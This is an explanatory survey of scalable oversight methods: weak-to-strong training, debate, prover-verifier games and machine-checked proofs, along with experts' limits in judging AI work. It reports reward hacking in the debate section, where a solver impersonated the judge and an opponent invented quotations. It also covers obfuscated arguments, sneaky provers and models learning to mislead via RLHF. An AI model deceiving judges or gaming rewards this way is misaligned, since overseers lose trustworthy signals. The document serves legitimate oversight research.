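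Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. It also never gave the passages to the reward models, so the reward couldn't depend on whether an answer was correct, and the model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

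Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward, using a newer model that received whole passages and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain a model on the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

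In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the design. They point out that many developers cut long texts, and that real supervisors don't have time to check a long article for every answer.

The result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, since a competent developer would give the reward model the passage. It is better evidence about training with a judge that can't recognise a correct answer, where the model became more persuasive but not more accurate.

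### Experts judging plans and AI verdicts

Proposing research ideas is closer to the tasks for which developers want rewards based on expert reasoning. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language technology, written either by an expert or by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned idea, then wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers had given the ideas alone.

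| Score | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.0 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Excitement | 5.7 → 3.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| Overall | 5.4 → 3.4 | 4.6 → 4.0 |

A reward based on reviewers' approval of the bare ideas would have favoured the AI's, although they did no better than the human ones when carried out. The AI ideas' final scores were lower, but with so few projects the difference could be chance. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and for most measures the early scores were only weakly related to the later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. Its evidence about the reviewers is less likely to be out of date, because they overrated the model's ideas even though nobody had trained it to please them.

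Experts also miss errors on material well within their field. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. If one rating in ten were wrong, about two-thirds of the ratings they rejected would be correct. Errors that arose from training the system against these experts could be harder to spot than the planted ones.

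Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the problem to get worse as AI systems take on research into making more advanced AI safe. They give three reasons that bear on approval:

- Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
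- Some correct solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it explains why an expert's record of catching human errors may poorly predict how well they will catch an AI's. Bowkis and colleagues add that science usually corrects bad judgements through later experiments. That is less reassuring when the first bad judgement could lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

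### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Experts can sometimes learn to recognise, and even produce, solutions that were beyond them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

To find an idea, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's internal activity t moves into each. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

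v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move. They treated v as a concept behind the preferred plan. They kept it only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Individual gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

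In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster missed the idea but called it "clever" after studying the calculations.

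The study was small and had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for odd moves. The grandmasters may also have understood more than their scores show. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments after the lesson but chose another.

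The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts when selecting for teachability. However, AlphaZero's thinking has something in common with human thinking. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's internal activity, although it never trained on a human game.

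The lesson worked partly because AlphaZero had proved its strength by winning games, which gave everyone good reason to trust it. If an AI system taught economists an unfamiliar way to assess a policy, they might learn it just as readily if it were wrong. Teaching can make a better strategy easier to recognise, but someone still has to establish that it is better.

### Whether to lift the ceiling

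In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to human data because it can't contain discoveries that people haven't made. They also object to what they call "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows its outcome. According to *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated the objection to human data in an April 2026 interview with *WIRED*.

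Silver and Sutton also argue that an imitator inherits its teachers' errors. An agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same.

Their alternative is a "grounded" reward, measured from what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor's on exam results. People can still supply the reward if they report the consequences of an action. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. Si and colleagues' findings support this distinction, since reviewers who saw the experimental results scored the AI's ideas very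 differently from those who saw only the proposals.

But most grounded signals capture only part of what people want. For example, a tutor can raise exam results by drilling students on likely questions without improving their understanding of the subject. Silver and Sutton suggest using people's satisfaction to adjust how a system combines its signals, but this makes the reward depend partly on human approval again. Chandna and colleagues criticise Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they also note that training on users' feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

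Others see a benefit in keeping rewards close to human reasoning, because a supervisor can more easily predict and check a system that works by familiar methods. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces are an early example of this second problem.

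Readability also matters when the answer is right. According to Li and colleagues, mathematicians have complained that AI proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. In the Euclid experiment, about 40% of the AI's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models tended to rebuild an argument from first principles where a person would cite an established theorem. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter arguing that solving problems is only a means to understanding. By that standard, a reward for human-like proofs measures something that a proof checker does not.

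The other safety argument is about reward hacking, where a learner earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. A learner that stays near its experts' methods finds fewer errors to exploit in a learned reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight, and cite AlphaGo as evidence that RL won't keep an agent inside it.

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately accept a similar limit in MONA, their proposed training method. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, but never for what happens later, so training doesn't encourage the learner to adopt long plans that the overseer wouldn't understand. They acknowledge that MONA will also miss excellent strategies that nobody understands, and they didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered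 limited.

A reward learned from expert reasoning provides these safety benefits only if it scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Scoring the reasoning also penalises better methods that are unfamiliar to experts, so developers can't remove that penalty and keep the full benefit of familiar reasoning. It also trains the model to write as experts do, which can make a wrong solution more convincing.

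The case for a ceiling is weakest when experts could recognise a better solution, because the reward then suppresses discoveries people could have checked and used. The case is much stronger when experts can't recognise the solution and no verifier exists. Without the ceiling, the AI might find a brilliant solution, but nobody could reliably tell it from a persuasive mistake.

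## Oversight methods that try to reach beyond the expert

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't do or judge unaided. These methods give the supervisor something easier to judge than a whole solution. They differ in how much easier it is and in what happens when the supervisor still misjudges it.

### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

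Nobody can yet test how people would supervise an AI system far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, such as whether each of a set of answers is right. Its accuracy afterwards is the weak performance.
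2. Use the small model to label more examples, and fine-tune a large model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included. The student's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling performance, an estimate of what the student could have reached with a perfect supervisor.

Burns and colleagues summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

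PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 78%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%. The student has gained 18 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the copy, so the PGR is 60%. A PGR of zero means the student only matches its supervisor, as the score ceiling implies, and 100% means it does as well as the copy trained on correct labels.

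*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that in the 2023 experiments, a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap when all its labels came from a GPT-2-level model. This is surprising because the student trains only to reproduce the labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) mentions a possible explanation. A large pretrained model may not need to learn any new abilities from fine-tuning, so the labels only have to show which ability to use. But the same paper found that PGR fell steadily as the supervisor's accuracy dropped further below what the student could achieve, which is discouraging for people who hope to supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

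Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result about when the student improves on its supervisor. It covers tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. If f is the true function, w the supervisor's and s the student's, then

error of s ≤ error of w − average (s − w)²

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's average squared disagreement with the supervisor is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the true function but not all of the supervisor's mistakes, and that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, so that averaging any two of them gives another. Training finds the function in this set closest to the supervisor's labels. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point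 inside brings you closer to every point in the set, including the true function.

The student therefore gains by failing to copy some of the labels. If it reproduces every label, the disagreement is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes similar theoretical results, in which the gain comes from mistakes the strong model cannot fit.

A large language model can learn to reproduce most of its supervisor's mistakes if they follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor marks every solution without subtotals as wrong, including correct solutions that add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them. The student model could learn to recognise correct solutions, but recognising subtotals fits the labels better, so enough training should lead it to do that and reject pairing too. Labels can therefore impose the same strategy ceiling as demonstrations.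 Random mistakes are less of a problem, since no simple rule reproduces them and a learner can average them out.

Stopping training early can help. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its error bounds that a student trained for too long overfits the supervisor's labels. Other theoretical work relies on the student having greater capacity than its supervisor or a stronger restraint against overfitting. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* examines a case in linear regression where the student needs neither, but linear regression is very different from judging research.

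Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its predictions, so that it can depart from a label to which it assigns low probability. This improved results on most of their language datasets. But the term helps only where the student's predictions are better than the supervisor's labels, and a model trained on human text may have the same prejudices as the experts.

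Research in 2026 has largely turned to passing on what a weak model has learned without the rest of its behaviour. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that training a strong student to match a weaker model's probabilities holds it to a less capable policy and damages abilities it already has. *Allspark* (2026) instead compares a weak model before and after RL. As in *Beyond Imitation*, the reward for an output is the rise in its log-probability between the two versions, but here a stronger model trains on it. If RL raises a small model's use of pairing from 2% to 10%, the strong student is rewarded for pairing and can learn to use it more than 10% of the time. This avoids copying the weak model's habits, but the improvement passed on comes from the reward the weak model trained on, so the method still needs a trustworthy reward.

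Weak-to-strong training therefore works only if people label examples correctly often enough and the student doesn't learn to repeat their mistakes. People can't easily tell whether it has worked, because calculating the PGR requires correct labels, which they don't have.

### Debating before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a model. Training rewards each system for winning, so each has a reason to point out flaws that the judge would otherwise miss.

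The adding problem shows why this could save the judge a lot of work. Suppose one debater claims that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,060, when the true total is 5,050. The rules make it split the claim in two, so it says that the first 50 numbers add up to 1,275 and the other 50 to 3,785. Its opponent knows that 3,785 is wrong and disputes that half, which the debater must then split in turn. After at most seven splits, the dispute is about a single number, such as whether 73 equals 83. The judge has checked at most seven additions instead of 99, and doubling the length of the sum would add only one more round.

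Irving, Christiano and Amodei generalised this into a theorem in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations can check the answer to any problem in the class NP if somebody supplies a short proof. The same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if two perfect players debate before it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with modest memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time, such as working out who wins in many board games. Computer scientists believe that it is far larger than NP. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes in the small checks it has to do.

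A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of a real opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) describes one way to do this, called an obfuscated argument. The debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, and its opponent can't find the false one even if it knows that one exists. If one of 1,000 subclaims is false, an opponent that has to guess has a one in 1,000 chance of challenging it.

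In prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, breaks the problem into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose the estimator gives each of the 1,000 subclaims a probability of 99.9%. If they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument provides little support for its conclusion. The prover can't fix this by challenging one probability, because raising a single subclaim from 99.9% to 100% hardly changes the overall probability.

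This protection can also block correct arguments. An honest argument with 1,000 true steps gets a probability of only 37% if the estimator can't be more than 99.9% certain of each step. At 99.99% per step, it would get about 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Without this assumption, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but a correct argument may fail to win.

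In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test so far of debate as a training method. They trained a single Google model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to act as both solver and opponent on competition-style mathematics problems. The solver writes a solution, and the opponent argues that it is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if six favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the opponent gets 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

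| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing an opponent | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, and even the model trained without an opponent scored higher. The score ceiling does not hold here, probably because checking a solution is often easier than writing one.

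The gain of two percentage points is small, but debate also kept the model from getting worse afterwards. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With an opponent, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

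The opponent also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think training with debate will usually lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But a strict limit can prevent the opponent from explaining a subtle error. Even under the limit, the opponent rarely conceded late in training, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions.

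When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the opponent began to bluff by making up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the stronger judge's level. That is encouraging for debates with more turns, though the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

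*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about human judges. People chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject they knew little about, and about half began with a false belief about it, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the benefit seems to come from reading both sides.

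People were still wrong in about four cases out of ten, compared with five if they had guessed. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win, and such training might make debaters more persuasive on both sides.

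A human judge in a debate must be able to tell whether a specific objection is sound, but doesn't have to understand the whole solution. The debaters may also use the transcript for other purposes, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest arguments can disclose information they shouldn't.

### Training solutions to be checkable

A judge may have no opponent to rely on, and can then follow only what the solution itself makes clear. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, train models to write solutions that are easy to check. Their method alternates between three kinds of training:

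- A small checking model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues call it a verifier, but it can be fooled.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the checking model accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the checking model accepts.

The sneaky prover gives the checking model difficult examples of mistakes. Over several rounds, the checking model became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. The training therefore produces one model that is easier to supervise and one that is harder, and developers must know which one they are using.

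Developers can tell during training whether each prover has done its job, because the problems have known answers. For research plans, they would have to hope that a habit of clear writing learned on checkable problems carries over.

Writing for a weaker reader can also make the solver less accurate, and this loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax. Suppose a solver gets the right total 99% of the time by pairing numbers and 91% of the time by keeping a running total. The checking model accepts 60% of correct solutions that use pairing and 95% of those that use a running total. If the solver gets a reward of 1 for each correct solution that the checking model accepts, the average reward is 0.59 for pairing and 0.86 for a running total. Training therefore favours running totals, and accuracy drops from 99% to 91%. The solver is now limited by what the checking model can follow, even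 if no expert ever provided a demonstration.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve a problem and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a weaker reader can check it. The solver doesn't change during this training. It can still pair numbers, while the translator writes out the pairs and shows why there are 50 of them. In the paper's experiments, this preserved accuracy and made the solutions qualitatively easier to follow, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

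The translation must also be faithful to how the solver got its answer. The game's rewards are meant to prevent the translator from writing a simple, convincing argument that has nothing to do with the solver's reasoning. Even a faithful translator can't help if, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, some correct solutions depend on arguments that no person can follow. Prover-verifier training requires that people can check each step and see that the steps lead to the conclusion, while a debate may only require the judge to settle the one step in dispute.

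### Proofs that nobody has to read

A proof doesn't have to be readable if a computer can check it. Languages such as Lean and Rocq let a person or a model write a mathematical proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing an excellent job for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again. Used as a reward, such a checker is a verifier in the strict sense, so a valid proof earns the same reward even if it looks unfamiliar to experts.

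People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The main statement takes one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Any mathematician can confirm that this is Fermat's theorem without reading the rest.

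Statements about software are longer and harder to get right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on large numbers of generated inputs. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so testing cannot cover them all.

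The project turned these tests into statements to prove, one for each of 239 small test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Each states that the compiled program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the program). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Claude also patched bugs and found some that had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks, whereas formal verification has traditionally taken experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) give different lengths for the proofs, 180 million and a billion lines, but nobody could review either amount by hand.

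The statement covers much less than "verified" might suggest. A library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle could satisfy it, as long as it exited normally and no assertion checked the picture. The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of a computer, with one thread, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and simplified Linux behaviour. If the model doesn't match the real machine, the guarantee may not hold. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the proved properties instead.

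A small omission can make a statement almost useless. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but the statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The kernel can't detect the omission, because the proof is valid.

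Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, identifies checking specifications as the central bottleneck, since only the user can say whether a specification is correct. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct reports that when it formalised a paper, writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs. People had to compare each line with the paper's meaning, and they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions to make them readable.

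In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging system. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. People therefore have to review only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to review and leaves plenty of room for mistakes. A person guides the agent that writes the specification, and the agents that write the proofs can't change it after it is approved. Without that separation, an agent rewarded for every proved statement would do best by writing statements that look strong but are easy to prove.

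One way to test a specification is to try it on programs with known faults. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) reports that DeepMind researchers ran their system on older versions of Signal with vulnerabilities that have since been repaired. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification. This is good evidence that the specification excludes known kinds of flaw, but the test can't show whether it would also exclude a kind that nobody has thought of.

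The software that runs a formally verified program can also fail. *who watches the watchers* reports a bug in Lean's runtime, the code that runs Lean programs. A compression program with a machine-checked proof relied on this runtime, but the proof didn't cover it.

### A plan that every expert would reject

Suppose an AI system proposes a new battery made from a compound that every chemist expects to fall apart within days, because a rule that has held for all similar compounds predicts it. Every expert would reject the plan at first sight. But the plan includes an unusual coating that keeps the compound stable, and the battery would work. The table gives the most likely result if each method supplied the reward.

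| Method | Treatment of the plan | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Probably penalises it | Whether the student learns the experts' rule from their labels |
| Debate | Rewards or penalises it | Whether the judge can follow the evidence about the coating |
| Prover-verifier training | Rewards or penalises it | Whether the checking model accepts the written case, and whether anyone knows that the plan works |
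| Machine-checked proof | Fails to decide | Whether anyone can state precisely what it means for the battery to work |

Weak-to-strong training does badly because all the experts make the same mistake for the same reason. They reject every plan that uses such compounds, and a strong student can easily learn this pattern from their labels. The student might still favour the plan if it had already learned enough chemistry to cast doubt on the rule and this training stopped early. But developers who compared its answer with the experts' labels would count it as an error.

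Debate gives the plan a better chance, because the system defending it can direct the judge to the coating. If the judge hears only the plan and one critique, the opponent can cite the familiar rule and probably win. A rebuttal lets the defender explain why the rule doesn't apply. But the judge would be much like the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment who started with a false belief, many of whom did not change their minds. Prover-estimator debate may also fail to get the plan accepted if the case for the coating depends on hundreds of slightly uncertain steps.

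A checking model has an advantage over the chemists because it can learn from results instead of opinions. If it were trained on past plans with known outcomes, some of them surprising, it might not reproduce the experts' prejudice. But nobody has tried this plan, so the developers can't tell whether its author is acting as a helpful prover or a sneaky one. They would have to rely on the checking model's assessment alone, and reward the plan only if its argument resembled arguments that had turned out to be right.

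A proof checker's result wouldn't depend on the chemists' opinion. The checker could verify a proof that the coating keeps the compound stable in a particular mathematical model, however unfamiliar the method, but it couldn't verify that the model describes a real battery. The chemists could therefore accept the proof and still reject the plan because they disagreed with the model's assumptions.

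Suppose the coating doesn't work, but the plan describes it so well that the experts change their minds. Weak-to-strong training would then reward the plan, because its labels would be favourable. In a debate, the opponent would earn a reward for finding the flaw. In prover-verifier training, the checking model would at least have practised on deliberately misleading solutions. A proof checker would reject a false calculation but accept a correct one based on false assumptions about the coating.

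Debate could still help settle either case by narrowing the dispute to a claim that somebody can test. If both systems agree that the plan depends on whether a coated sample survives for a week, a chemist can make one and test it for that long. The judge then doesn't need an opinion about the coating, and the result provides an outcome reward for the one step the experts couldn't judge.
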